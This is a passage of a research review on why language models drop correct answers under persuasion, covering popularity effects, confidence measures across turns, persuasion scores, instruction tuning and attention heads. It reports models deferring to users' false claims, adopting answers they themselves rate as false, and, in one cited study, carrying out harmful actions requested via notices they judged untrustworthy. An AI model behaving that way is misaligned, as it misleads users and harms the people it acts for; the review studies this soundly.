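The paper's correlations are easy to misread because they measure persuasion rather than resistance. For Llama-2, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with a score for how far the passage shifted the model's answers, so answers about facts with more edits tended to shift less. Jeripity Venkata cites the same figure as a correlation with resistance, which would mean the opposite.

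Subject popularity had a correlation of +0.10 with the shift, so passages shifted answers about popular subjects slightly more. This goes against the hypothesis, but popularity accounts for only 1% of the variation in the shift.

Marjanović and colleagues ran a separate regression on whether the model adopted the passage's answer or stuck to its own, and there popularity had the expected effect. They call the regression logistic, but its intercepts equal the average adoption rates, so its coefficients can be read as changes in percentage points. The table shows the change for each increase of one standard deviation:

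| Model | Edits to the fact | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Mistral | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen2 | −7 | −6 | −4 |

Popularity is a weak predictor here, and the number of edits is not much stronger. Augenstein (2025) revisited the study in a keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, published as a paper in 2026. She describes a fact's changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign that a model will resist a passage, ahead of popularity. The lecture adds no new data, and for Mistral the popularity of the answer had a slightly larger coefficient than the number of edits.

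In Jeripity Venkata's regression, popularity had an effect but the number of edits did not. He attributes the difference from the *DYNAMICQA* results to subject matter, since *DYNAMICQA* contains changing facts and PopQA mostly stable ones. But Marjanović and colleagues took both their static and edited facts from PopQA. The results more likely differ because they counted edits to the particular fact, while he counted edits to the subject's whole entry. An edit may also correct an error or add a detail, so many of their "changing" facts may never have changed in the world.

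### Models with a known amount of exposure

All of these studies estimate how often a model has seen a fact, whereas Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) set the number themselves in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games. In each game the player has two tools and must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but the other tool, such as a hammer, does.

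When the key fails, the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock. If a rule changes in a share *v* of games, the probability that it has changed after *k* failures is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. For *v* = 0.05, the probability rises from 5% before any failure to 21% after one, 57% after two and 87% after three. The players in the training games switched tools with exactly these probabilities, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could compare each model with the ideal response.

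The experiment varied how often a rule appeared, from 900 games to 90,000. More exposure made the models respond more to evidence. They matched the ideal response closely for common rules, but each failure of the key moved them less for rare ones. If exposure made a rule harder to dislodge, the models would instead have stuck with the key longest for the most common rules.

This makes sense because the games taught both which tool normally works and how often that stops being true. A model that had seen a rule 90,000 times had learned both well. Ordinary text may work similarly. A model that reads thousands of articles about a football club learns who manages it, but also that managers are often replaced. If this explanation is right, repetition should protect a fact only when the text also shows that the fact is stable.

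The result applies only partly to misinformation. The evidence in the games came from the model's own failed actions, while a persuader makes claims that may be lies. The models were tiny, had a vocabulary of 108 tokens and were never trained on natural language. In the games, the model was right to respond to the evidence, whereas in a persuasion test it should keep its answer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also gave the game to OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pretraining, and got the opposite result. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time for rules it held weakly and 74% of the time for rules it held strongly. They measured the strength of each rule from the model's own probabilities, so this is evidence that confidence predicts resistance, but it doesn't show that frequency does. Even before any failure, the model was less likely to choose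 the alternative tool for strong rules, which accounts for part of the difference.

### How many turns does a fact survive?

Testing whether common facts take longer to overturn requires challenging a model on each fact several times and recording when its answer changes. No published study appears to have done this and compared common facts with rarer ones. Jeripity Venkata's two-turn conversations contain only one contradiction, because the model uses the first turn to answer. Huang and colleagues record the turn at which the model changes its answer over four rounds of persuasion, but they compare it with the model's stated confidence, not with the fact's popularity.

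Studies that measure only when models give way disagree about how long they resist. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tested eight models, 2,453 conversations ended with the model adopting the pushed answer. The model first gave that answer right after the first push in 84.0% of these conversations, and after the third in only 6.6%. But *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) put GPT-4o through ten rounds of identical pressure on correct medical decisions, and the first flip typically came in rounds four to six.

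If most flips happen at the first challenge, popular facts may last longer on average only because fewer of them flip then. Suppose that the first challenge flips 40% of obscure facts and 20% of popular ones, and that each later challenge flips 5% of the remaining facts in both groups. After four challenges, 51% of the obscure facts and 69% of the popular ones survive, even though the two groups are equally durable after the first challenge. A useful study would therefore report the share of still-correct answers that flip at each turn, for each level of popularity.

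It would also need a set-up in which models do not immediately abandon all the common facts. When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the false sentence about a capital twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size favoured the false city 85% to 97% of the time. With rates that high, any advantage for better-known countries can only be small.

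## What happens to confidence while the model is being persuaded?

A model's confidence in a correct answer tends to fall as a persuader keeps arguing, even if the model never changes its answer. But different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions during the same conversation, and some change even when nobody is arguing.

### Erosion before a flip

Huang and colleagues tracked stated confidence through their four rounds of persuasion. They asked six models (GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, two Llama models and two Qwen models) for a yes/no answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 5. The questions came from BoolQ, PubMedQA (medical research questions) and LatentHatred (questions about whether posts contain hate speech). GPT-4o had answered each one with a probability of at least 95%.

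Answers that eventually flipped started with an average confidence rating of 4.2, and their ratings fell in each round until the flip. Answers that started at 4 or 5 lost confidence gradually, while those that started between 1 and 3 often fell almost to zero by the second round. This suggests that the first rating helps predict how long an answer will last, but the evidence is a set of plots without a statistical test. As noted earlier, Qwen 2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern.

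Huang and colleagues suggest that falling confidence could serve as an early warning. Their plots can't show how well this would work, because they average over conversations that ended in the same turn. Suppose confidence drops from 5 to 1 in a single step in three conversations, after the first message in one, the second in another and the third in the last. The average falls smoothly from 5 to 3.7, 2.3 and 1, even though each drop was sudden. Some models also flip too early for a warning, such as Llama 3.2-3B, which made 82.5% of its flips right after the first message.

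To be useful, a warning sign must also be rare among the answers a model keeps. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, which tests models that answer questions about images. They used 920 multiple-choice questions that all 11 models had answered correctly, and argued with each model for a wrong option for up to four rounds. For InternVL3-8B, an open model that kept about half of its answers, they compared the probabilities of the options before and after persuasion.

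Among the answers that InternVL3-8B kept, the share with a probability above 99% fell from 84.9% to 38.8%. An alarm triggered by a fall from above 99% would therefore have gone off for at least 46% of these answers. Farm showed a less uniform pattern for Llama-2 and Vicuna. After four turns, the probabilities of the answers they kept had spread towards both low and high values.

When InternVL3-8B switched to a false answer, it sometimes gave that answer a high probability. Before the persuasion, 98.9% of the false answers it later adopted had a probability below 25%. Afterwards, 28.7% were in the highest probability band. High confidence late in a conversation therefore doesn't mean that the model has kept its original answer. The questions were about an image that was still available to the model, so the result may not apply to facts it has to recall.

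### Asking for a rating changes the answers

When the models were asked to rate their confidence, average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Huang and colleagues had expected it to rise, because research on people suggests that stating one's confidence strengthens a belief. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. With the ordinary persuasive messages, Qwen 2.5-7B's robustness on the hate-speech questions fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

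The six exceptions were Llama 3.2-3B on all three datasets, Mistral 7B on BoolQ and PubMedQA, and Llama 3.3-70B on PubMedQA. These are six of the seven combinations with the lowest robustness before the models had to give ratings, between 1.5% and 12.7%. Scores that low have little room to fall, so the exceptions don't show that ratings protect weak models. But some of the gains are too large to dismiss as noise around a low score, such as Mistral's 36.3-point rise on BoolQ.

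Huang and colleagues offer three explanations for the losses: ratings may bring out hidden doubts, they may have little connection to what the model has stored, or the extra task may interfere with holding on to an answer. The test's design narrows this down a little, because the questions that check the model's answer are kept out of its conversation with the persuader. If the request for a rating appears only in those questions, the ratings cannot build up over the conversation, and the losses must come from how the model answers when it also has to rate itself.

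In either case, measuring confidence affects the outcome, so a researcher who wants to use stated confidence as a predictor should collect it in a separate conversation and run the persuasion test without ratings.

### The same answers under different messages

In an October 2026 preprint, Tran examined which part of a user's message changes the model's answer. He distinguishes the user's act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from any answer the message supplies. His main test used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model first answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. He then continued each conversation from that first answer, which stayed visible to the model, using a different second message each time.

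| Second message | Correct answers that turned wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that turned correct (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that repeats the model's answer | 2 | 0 |
| Request to answer again, changing only if sure | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 |
| Objection with a false answer | 30 | 0 |
| Objection without an answer | 71 | 12 |
| False answer alone | 77 | 1 |
| Correct answer alone | 10 | 57 |
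| Objection with the correct answer | 15 | 65 |

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer a user supplies, not because the user objects, agrees or asks again. This fits the corrections well, since supplying the correct answer fixed most errors, with or without an objection, while asking again or agreeing fixed almost none. The conclusion is less accurate when the model was already correct. An objection that supplied no answer overturned 60% of correct answers, nearly as many as a false answer without an objection (65%). Tran describes this as instability without a direction, but the user still loses the correct answer.

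Adding a false answer to an objection reduced the losses from 71 to 30. In Farm, it was likewise easier to persuade GPT-4 that its answer was false than to persuade it of a specific alternative. A specific alternative may give the model something to check and reject, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of alternative was most effective without an objection. The exact wording probably matters too. Across a set of everyday paraphrases, false answers overturned correct ones on 32.5% of all questions, or about 65 of 200 if the same questions were used throughout.

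The 10 and 15 losses after a message with the correct answer are mostly scoring errors. In at least 80% of the losses in the last row, the first answer also matched the correct answer under a looser check.

### Four measures in one conversation

Tran also recorded four measures of confidence before and after the second message: stated confidence, length-normalised answer probability, P(True), and a linear probe that he trained on the first answers and then left unchanged. The table gives the average change across all 200 questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

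| Second message | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objection with a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objection with the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed with the model. Tran attributes this to the number of turns rather than to evidence. But confidence fell by only 0.01 after the message "Again, briefly", which also adds a turn, so the wording of the message must matter too.

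Answer probability rose when the model repeated its first answer. That answer was already in the conversation, and a model can predict words more easily when they have recently appeared in the text. The same applies to a false answer the user has supplied. Answer probability in later turns therefore partly measures how easy the answer is to copy. Tran cites earlier work that tracked calibration turn by turn with a score called ECE@T, found that answer probability can rise when a model switches to a wrong answer, and trained a calibrator to correct it.

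P(True) changed most clearly under persuasion. After an objection with a false answer, it fell by an average of 0.845 on the 30 answers that flipped, 0.171 on answers that were wrong both before and after the objection, and about 0.14 on the correct answers that the model kept (calculated from the other averages). As in the image experiment, confidence fell even when the answer did not flip.

P(True) can't exceed 1, so after falling by 0.845 on flipped answers it must average 0.155 or less. Tran compares the second reading with the correctness of the second answer, so the second reading is presumably for the new, false answer. If so, Qwen gave the user's answer while rating it as probably false, which would fit the idea that some flips come from deference rather than a change of belief. This result would be less surprising if the true-or-false question left out the persuader's text, because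 Qwen would then be judging the false answer from its stored knowledge alone.

### Calibration before and after

For the objection with a false answer, Tran calculated ECE and AUROC on the 195 questions with usable ratings in both turns:

| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Answer probability | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
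| Probe, on questions held out from training | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

AUROC here measures how well each confidence measure distinguishes answers that are right at that moment from those that are wrong. Before the persuasion, all the measures except stated confidence score about equally well. Afterwards, only P(True) still scores as well, and stated confidence scores higher than answer probability. A researcher who compared the measures only at the start of a conversation could therefore choose one that works poorly by the second turn.

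The lower ECE for stated confidence is not a real improvement, because Qwen's ratings remained about 0.3 too low. They averaged 0.28 when its accuracy was 0.59, and 0.10 when its accuracy had fallen to 0.44. A model that always stated a confidence of zero would have an ECE equal to its accuracy, so a persuader could lower its ECE by making it wrong more often.

An AUROC for resistance would compare the first readings of the 30 correct answers that flipped with those of the 89 that held, and none of these figures does that. Before generating any data, Tran registered a related hypothesis, that the probe would predict correctness after misleading persuasion better than stated confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so the test did not support the hypothesis, though the interval also left room for a real difference. Correctness after persuasion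 also depends on which answers were wrong from the start, so even a clear advantage for the probe would not have been direct evidence about resistance.

A second registered hypothesis was that persuasion would raise stated confidence while leaving the probe's estimate flat. It failed because stated confidence fell by 0.17. Tran reports both results and labels the analysis of the four measures as exploratory. He formed his explanations of its findings after seeing the data, so the explanations need testing on new models.

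### Answers that survive being asked again

Qwen's repeated errors also test whether stable answers resist persuasion. Qwen got 81 questions wrong both before and after it was asked to answer again. Further requests had corrected only three of these errors by the tenth turn, and starting a new conversation corrected none. But when the user supplied the correct answer in the third turn, Qwen adopted it for 75% to 95% of the questions, depending on the wording.

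Asking the same question in a new conversation is a weak test. Tran always had the model pick its most likely token, so the answer should be nearly the same. The repeated requests are more informative, because the conversation changes each time. They show that the model can keep an answer through many requests to reconsider and still drop it as soon as the user suggests a different answer. The same was true of correct answers. Asking the model to answer again overturned 5 of them, while stating only a false answer overturned 77.

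Tran repeated this part in two preregistered studies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, with 61 to 230 stable errors per model. Messages that supplied no answer corrected at most 10% of these errors in the main results, while messages with the correct answer corrected 71% to 94%. Even 71% is too high for Mistral, because the automatic scoring counted replies as corrections when they mentioned the correct answer only to reject it. When a language model checked the replies, Mistral's rates were 55% for one wording and 25% for another.

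The probe's reading after the second turn did not identify which errors would persist after the model was given the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.39 for Llama, 0.49 for Mistral and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, and all three intervals included 0.5. Few errors persisted, so these estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to prefer a mid-conversation probe for this purpose.

Tran also gave the models real sentences from documents about each question. He tested up to 150 correct answers per model, all of which the model had kept when asked to answer again. Sentences that didn't contain the correct answer still led the models to abandon 22% to 70% of these answers, depending on the model. Keeping an answer after one request to reconsider was therefore a poor sign that a model would keep it, even after reading text that nobody had written to persuade.

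### What held on other models

The most general result was that objections corrected more errors when they supplied the correct answer. In every full-size test that Tran retained, across open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, these objections fixed at least four times as many errors as asking the model again or agreeing with it. The effects of objections with a false answer varied more. On 200 TriviaQA questions, they overturned 56 correct answers from Llama-3-8B but only 8 from Microsoft's Phi-4.

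Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell on all six sets of questions, but no other model family showed a consistent fall. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four main messages. Llama's ratings were mostly zero, so they could not show a reliable trend.

When Tran asked four more models to answer again, answer probability rose in all except Mistral, and P(True) changed by no more than 0.03. The sharp drop in P(True) after persuasion is the most promising signal in his study, but it is also one of the least tested, because he reports it only for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA.

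In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's reading rose for answers that stayed wrong on questions from its training set. Tran took this as a sign that the probe follows the answer a model keeps rather than the truth, but such a result can easily mislead. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated right from wrong first answers perfectly on those questions, with almost no calibration error, so it must have scored the wrong ones close to zero. Almost any change in the hidden state would then have raised the reading.

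Tran therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the probe had not seen. The rise was 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and smaller but clear for Llama-3-8B. It was close to zero for Qwen2-7B, negative for Mistral and Phi-4, and mixed for Qwen2.5-14B. He limits the claim to Qwen2.5-7B and treats the Llama result as support.

### Longer conversations without persuasion

A change in confidence after a persuasive message may be due to the longer conversation rather than the argument. Zhang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by adding a placebo to two of their guessing games, one about cities and one about objects. They replaced the latest clue with an uninformative exchange, such as a question about whether the hint was valid and the answer "Yes". They then compared confidence before the exchange, after it and after the real clue.

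The test made 40 comparisons across five measures, four open models and two games. The real clue changed confidence significantly in 27 of them and the placebo in 18. With a threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would produce about two significant placebo results. However, the placebo's effects had no consistent direction, and many were small.

P(True) varied the most. In the city game, the placebo raised it by 11.75 points in Llama 3.1 8B, more than the real clue did (9.69), and by 14.61 points in Qwen2.5 72B. The other two models showed no significant change. In the object game, it tended to fall after the placebo, by as much as 12.93 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Self-consistency changed less, and its largest significant rise was 5.79 points, in Qwen2.5 7B.

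Zhang and colleagues also tested P(Sufficient), a measure of whether the clues are enough to establish the answer. It often fell after the placebo, as it should when a new turn adds no information. The measure suits a guessing game but not a persuasion test, where support for a correct answer comes from the model's stored knowledge rather than the conversation.

The games also differ from persuasion in that the clues were helpful and most of the guesses were wrong, so the results do not show how much confidence in a known fact would change. They do show that a persuasion study needs a control conversation of the same length before researchers can attribute changes in confidence to the argument.

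The image study included such a control, though for accuracy rather than confidence. When the researchers replaced the persuasive paragraphs with neutral ones of similar length, Qwen-VL-2.5-7B and GPT-4o still answered almost all the questions correctly. Length alone may therefore change a confidence score without changing many answers.

### What a first reading can say about later turns

Tran's second messages all followed the same first answers, so any measurement taken before them was the same for every message. The number of correct answers lost still ranged from 2 to 77 depending on the message, and measurements of the fact alone cannot explain any of that variation. No level of initial confidence can therefore show that a fact is safe unless the message it has to withstand is also specified.

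A first confidence reading could still show which answers are more likely to flip. For it to do so across messages, the same answers must tend to flip most easily whatever the message. In Tran's data, most of the 30 answers that flipped after an objection with a false answer should then be among the 77 that flipped after the false answer alone. If the two sets were unrelated, about 19 of the 30 would overlap by chance, so an overlap close to 30 would support a ranking that holds across messages, and one close to 19 would count against it. The published totals do not include the overlap.

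The ranking may also become outdated as the conversation continues. To test this, researchers could take the answers that are still correct after each turn and check whether the first confidence reading or the latest one better predicts the next flip. The latest reading has the advantage of reflecting the arguments so far. But researchers usually measure confidence in the model's current answer, which is a different answer after a flip. They would need to measure confidence in the original answer and in the false answer being argued for separately at every turn, without leaving the question or the reading in the conversation.

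## Why do confidently held facts still give way?

A confidence score measures how sure the model is of its answer when the prompt contains only the question, not how far a challenge would move that answer. The same argument can therefore affect two answers very differently, even if the model was equally confident in both.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked older language models for the capitals of countries, kept the questions each model answered correctly, and then put a false statement about the capital before each question. Llama 2 7B gave the false capital 53.7% of the time when the statement was one plain sentence, but only 4.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 had rewritten it as a longer passage. The model knew the capitals equally well in both tests, so its confidence in them could not have predicted the difference.

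The text around a false claim also affects whether a model adopts it. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without help. The model adopted the false answer from an altered passage 58.2% of the time when the passage stood alone, and 38.3% of the time when four related documents came with it.

### Two scores for the effect of a message

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use one score for the message and another for the fact. The persuasion score measures how much a context (any text placed before a question) changes the probabilities of the possible answers. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

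persuasion score = Σ p(answer with the context) × ln [p(answer with the context) / p(answer)]

The sum covers all possible answers. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and it is 0 if the context changes nothing.

The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over a whole set of contexts, for one question about one person, place or thing. This average equals the mutual information between contexts and answers:

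susceptibility score = H(answers) − H(answers given the context)

Here H is entropy. The score is 0 if the answer is the same whatever the model reads, and high if the answer depends mostly on the context.

Suppose that two facts each have only one plausible wrong answer, and that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 in both cases. A false message then lowers the first probability to 0.95 and the second to 0.10:

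| | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the message | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability after the message | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Persuasion score of the message | 0.016 nats | 3.2 nats |
| Factor by which the message divides the odds | 2.6 | 441 |
| Susceptibility score of the fact | 0.003 nats | 0.48 nats |

The last row assumes that the model reads the false message half the time and harmless text the other half, and that the harmless text leaves the probability at 0.98. A researcher who saw only the first row would call the two facts equally secure.

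Neither score exactly measures whether an answer flips. A fall in the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.10 also flips the answer but scores only 0.55 nats. A context that strengthens the right answer also gets a positive score. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, deal with this second problem by measuring how far a context shifts the answers towards a chosen target.

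In the exact definition of susceptibility, p(answer) is also an average over all the contexts, whereas the persuasion scores in the table compare the model's answer after the message with its answer to the bare question. A fact's susceptibility would therefore be 0 if every context moved the model to the same wrong answer.

Du and colleagues calculated both scores for six Pythia models, using 122 types of question, such as a country's official language, each with 50 real entities and 50 invented ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones in 73 of the 122 types with open questions, and in 61 with yes/no questions. Familiarity helped, but they found no significant advantage in 40% to 50% of the types.

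Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.23). The clearest pattern was that very common facts rarely had high susceptibility, while rare facts could have high or low susceptibility.

These results provide little evidence about direct contradiction, because only 6 of the 600 contexts used to calculate each susceptibility score mentioned the entity in the question. The score combines how well the model resists false claims with how little unrelated text affects its answers. It also doesn't let researchers predict susceptibility without testing the model, because they have to show the model the contexts to calculate it.

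### Well-known facts that flipped

Capitals are among the most widely repeated facts, but a false statement can still lead models to get them wrong. In the single-sentence test by Jin and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gave the false capital for 40.8% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-J did so for 62.5%. In a similar test on official languages, Llama 2 7B followed the false statement 80.3% of the time.

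Newer models also give way on popular subjects. GPT-5.5 followed 71.0% of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences about his most popular subjects, even after stating its own answer. It had first answered 62% of all his questions correctly. Even if it did no better on the popular subjects, it must have answered about a third of those questions correctly at first and then followed the false sentence.

### Does better evidence override stored answers?

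One explanation is that coherent counter-evidence overrides stored answers more reliably than clumsy edits do. When Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, models ignored the change about half the time, but they nearly always followed the fluent passages that Xie and colleagues used. Jeripity Venkata attributes this gap to coherence. When only one name in a passage changes, the other details still fit the original answer, so the new one looks wrong.

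This comparison is correlational, because the two studies also used different models and questions, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence. His false sentences came with no supporting evidence, yet most of his models followed nearly all of them. A false claim may therefore not need elaborate support if nothing around it points to the right answer. Llama 2's behaviour on capitals is harder to explain, because the longer passage persuaded it far less than the false sentence alone. Perhaps the longer passages contained details that fitted the real capital, but that is a guess.

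*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) provides a better test. It introduces MisBelief, a collection of 4,800 false claims based on news articles. Models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), first without evidence and then with fabricated evidence. Some of the evidence was a first draft, and some had gone through rounds of revision to make it more credible.

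The first drafts had little effect. They never raised a model's average rating by more than 0.25 points at any level of difficulty, and they lowered GPT-5's rating of the subtlest claims from 1.94 to 1.72. After three rounds of revision, the evidence raised every model's ratings substantially:

| Model | Overt falsehoods, alone | Overt falsehoods, revised evidence | Subtle distortions, alone | Subtle distortions, revised evidence |
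|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.42 | 3.13 | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 1.38 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 3.36 |

The claims and models stayed the same while the evidence changed, so this is causal support for the idea that evidence quality matters. Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93.0%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. The average rise was about 1.6 points.

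Strong initial disbelief did little to slow the change. The models began much surer that the overt falsehoods were false, rating them 1.33 on average, compared with 2.13 for the subtle distortions. Yet ratings rose almost as much for the overt falsehoods (1.5 points) as for the subtle distortions (1.6 points). The overt falsehoods ended at a lower average rating mainly because they started lower. They finished at 2.86, just below the neutral point of 3, while the subtle distortions finished at 3.76.

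More capable models were not clearly safer. GPT-5's ratings rose more than Llama 3 8B's, and Qwen-turbo's rose more with reasoning on than with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model builds on the premises it is given instead of checking them, but they did not test this directly. They also conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B gave higher final ratings than Qwen2.5-32B. But the larger model's ratings also started higher and rose less.

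MisBelief does not measure confidence in stored facts, since a model may doubt a claim about a news story without knowing what really happened. A rating near 1 could also mean either 99% or 99.9% certainty. If the pattern carries over to stored facts, a fact held with 99% certainty would withstand poor evidence, and whether it withstood better evidence would depend on how strong that evidence was.

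### Training to use what the user supplies

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows requests. It may also teach the model to rely on whatever the user supplies, including falsehoods. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested this idea with the questions and misinformation from the Farm dataset. They put the false text in the same message as the question, in a separate user turn, or in a turn that appeared to come from the assistant. They then counted how many correct answers changed to the false answer that the text supported.

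All four base models were most susceptible when the false text appeared in the assistant's turn. After instruction tuning, all except Qwen2.5-7B were most susceptible when the text had its own user turn. Giving the text its own user turn, instead of including it with the question, raised the flip rate by 5 to 8 percentage points in most tuned models and by an average of 22 points in Mistral 7B.

Each pair of models shares the same pretraining, so the comparison is good causal evidence that later training shifts trust towards the user. When the misinformation was longer, the shift weakened and most of the tuned models behaved more like their base versions.

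A change in the ranking of the three places does not show that training makes models flip more often overall, because a tuned model could resist better in all three and still be most vulnerable to misinformation from the user. Instruction tuning also can't be the root cause of flips, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which never had it, flipped on capitals they could recall. It is still conjecture that assistants abandon confident answers because their training rewards using what the user supplies.

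If this is right, a model with 99% confidence in a fact could still state it correctly after reading a false statement in one part of the conversation, but get it wrong after reading the same statement in another. The confidence score would be the same in both cases, because the researcher measured it before adding the false statement to the conversation.

### Agreement without a changed belief

A model might also repeat the false answer without changing its own assessment of the fact. It will return to the correct answer in a fresh conversation whether or not that assessment changed, so it is more useful to test whether it can still give the correct answer while the false text is in its context.

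A model's instructions can affect whether it gives way. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer 100 questions only from the document, they followed the false sentence every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge on the same questions, the three closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini) followed it at most 12% of the time, but Llama still did so 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%.

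Only the instruction differed, so it caused the change. The three closed models could still retrieve their stored answers after reading the false sentence. However, the second instruction also warned that the document might be wrong, and someone who had sincerely believed the document might return to their original answer after such a warning. The experiment therefore does not show that the models had first followed the document without believing it.

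Other evidence suggests compliance. In Farm, models sometimes agreed with the persuader but still answered the side query correctly, and the Qwen model in Tran's study adopted false answers that it rated as probably false.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar gap between judgement and action in *Beyond Belief*. They gave five models simulated tools and 196 false notices from fictional organisations, such as requests for payments or changes to a schedule. Each model rated how credible a notice was, and a simulated user then asked it to do what the notice required. When models had rated a notice as untrustworthy (3 or lower out of 7), they still carried out the harmful action in between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of cases.

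Two further experiments suggest why. In one, the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without asking for the specific action. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, though legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. In the other, Kanaan and colleagues added recognisable signs of a scam. The models' average credibility rating fell by almost one point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. In this setting, the user's request influenced the models much more than their own credibility ratings did.

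The models had no stored knowledge about these fictional organisations, so the result applies to known facts only by analogy. The ratings are also self-reports, which may not reflect the models' internal assessments any better than their actions do.

Mere agreement explains some of Wan and colleagues' results less well. They asked the models for advice on 800 questions, and GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations after reading the false evidence. The evidence therefore affected more than the claims the model repeated, although a model that defers to a document might also follow that document when giving advice. A better test would ask a question whose answer depends on the fact, without mentioning the dispute. For example, after a user has insisted that Sydney is Australia's capital, the researcher could ask which city to fly to for a visit to the national parliament.

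There is good causal evidence that instructions can bring back stored answers, but the claim that most flips are only compliance is still conjecture. If that claim is true, a confidence of 99% may predict a model's answer fairly well when someone asks for its own knowledge, but poorly by default.

### Competition between memory and context

The most direct evidence about what happens inside a model concerns attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Jin and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 of these heads, and GPT-J process a question about a capital when a false statement comes first. Early layers build up information about the words, and later layers move information about the question to the position where the answer will appear. The later layers also contain what Jin and colleagues call memory heads, which then retrieve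 the stored capital, and context heads, which copy the false one from the text.

To find the important heads, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a run in which the false capital was missing or otherwise altered, and measured how the balance between the stored and false capitals changed. They then switched off the heads that worked most strongly against the answer they wanted. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, switching off context heads raised the use of stored capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the use of false capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%.

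These interventions are causal evidence that the heads affect which answer the models give. The heads that Jin and colleagues identified using facts about capitals also affected other kinds of facts, though less reliably. In GPT-2 XL, switching off context heads raised the rate at which the model gave its stored answer from 42.2% to 74.4% on questions about official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a set of questions whose answers were countries. The heads may also have other functions, and Jin and colleagues did not check how removing them affected the models' general abilities.

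Instructions affected these older models very differently from Jeripity Venkata's. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory reduced its use of stored capitals from 59.2% to 12.5%. The ability to ignore a false document on request therefore probably depends on later training, even if the competition between heads does not.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one with the real capital and one with a false capital. It output the real one 97.6% of the time, mainly by copying it from the text instead of recalling it. This may help explain why prior commitment protects an answer. Once the correct answer is in the conversation, the model can copy it as easily as the false one. Nobody has shown that this is the reason in current chat models.

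Later work has examined the opposite failure, in which models ignore a document. Jeripity Venkata cites *ReDeEP* (Sun and colleagues, 2025), which traced this partly to attention heads that lost the copied information and partly to other components that added too much stored knowledge. The same competition can therefore make a model rely too much on either its stored knowledge or the document.

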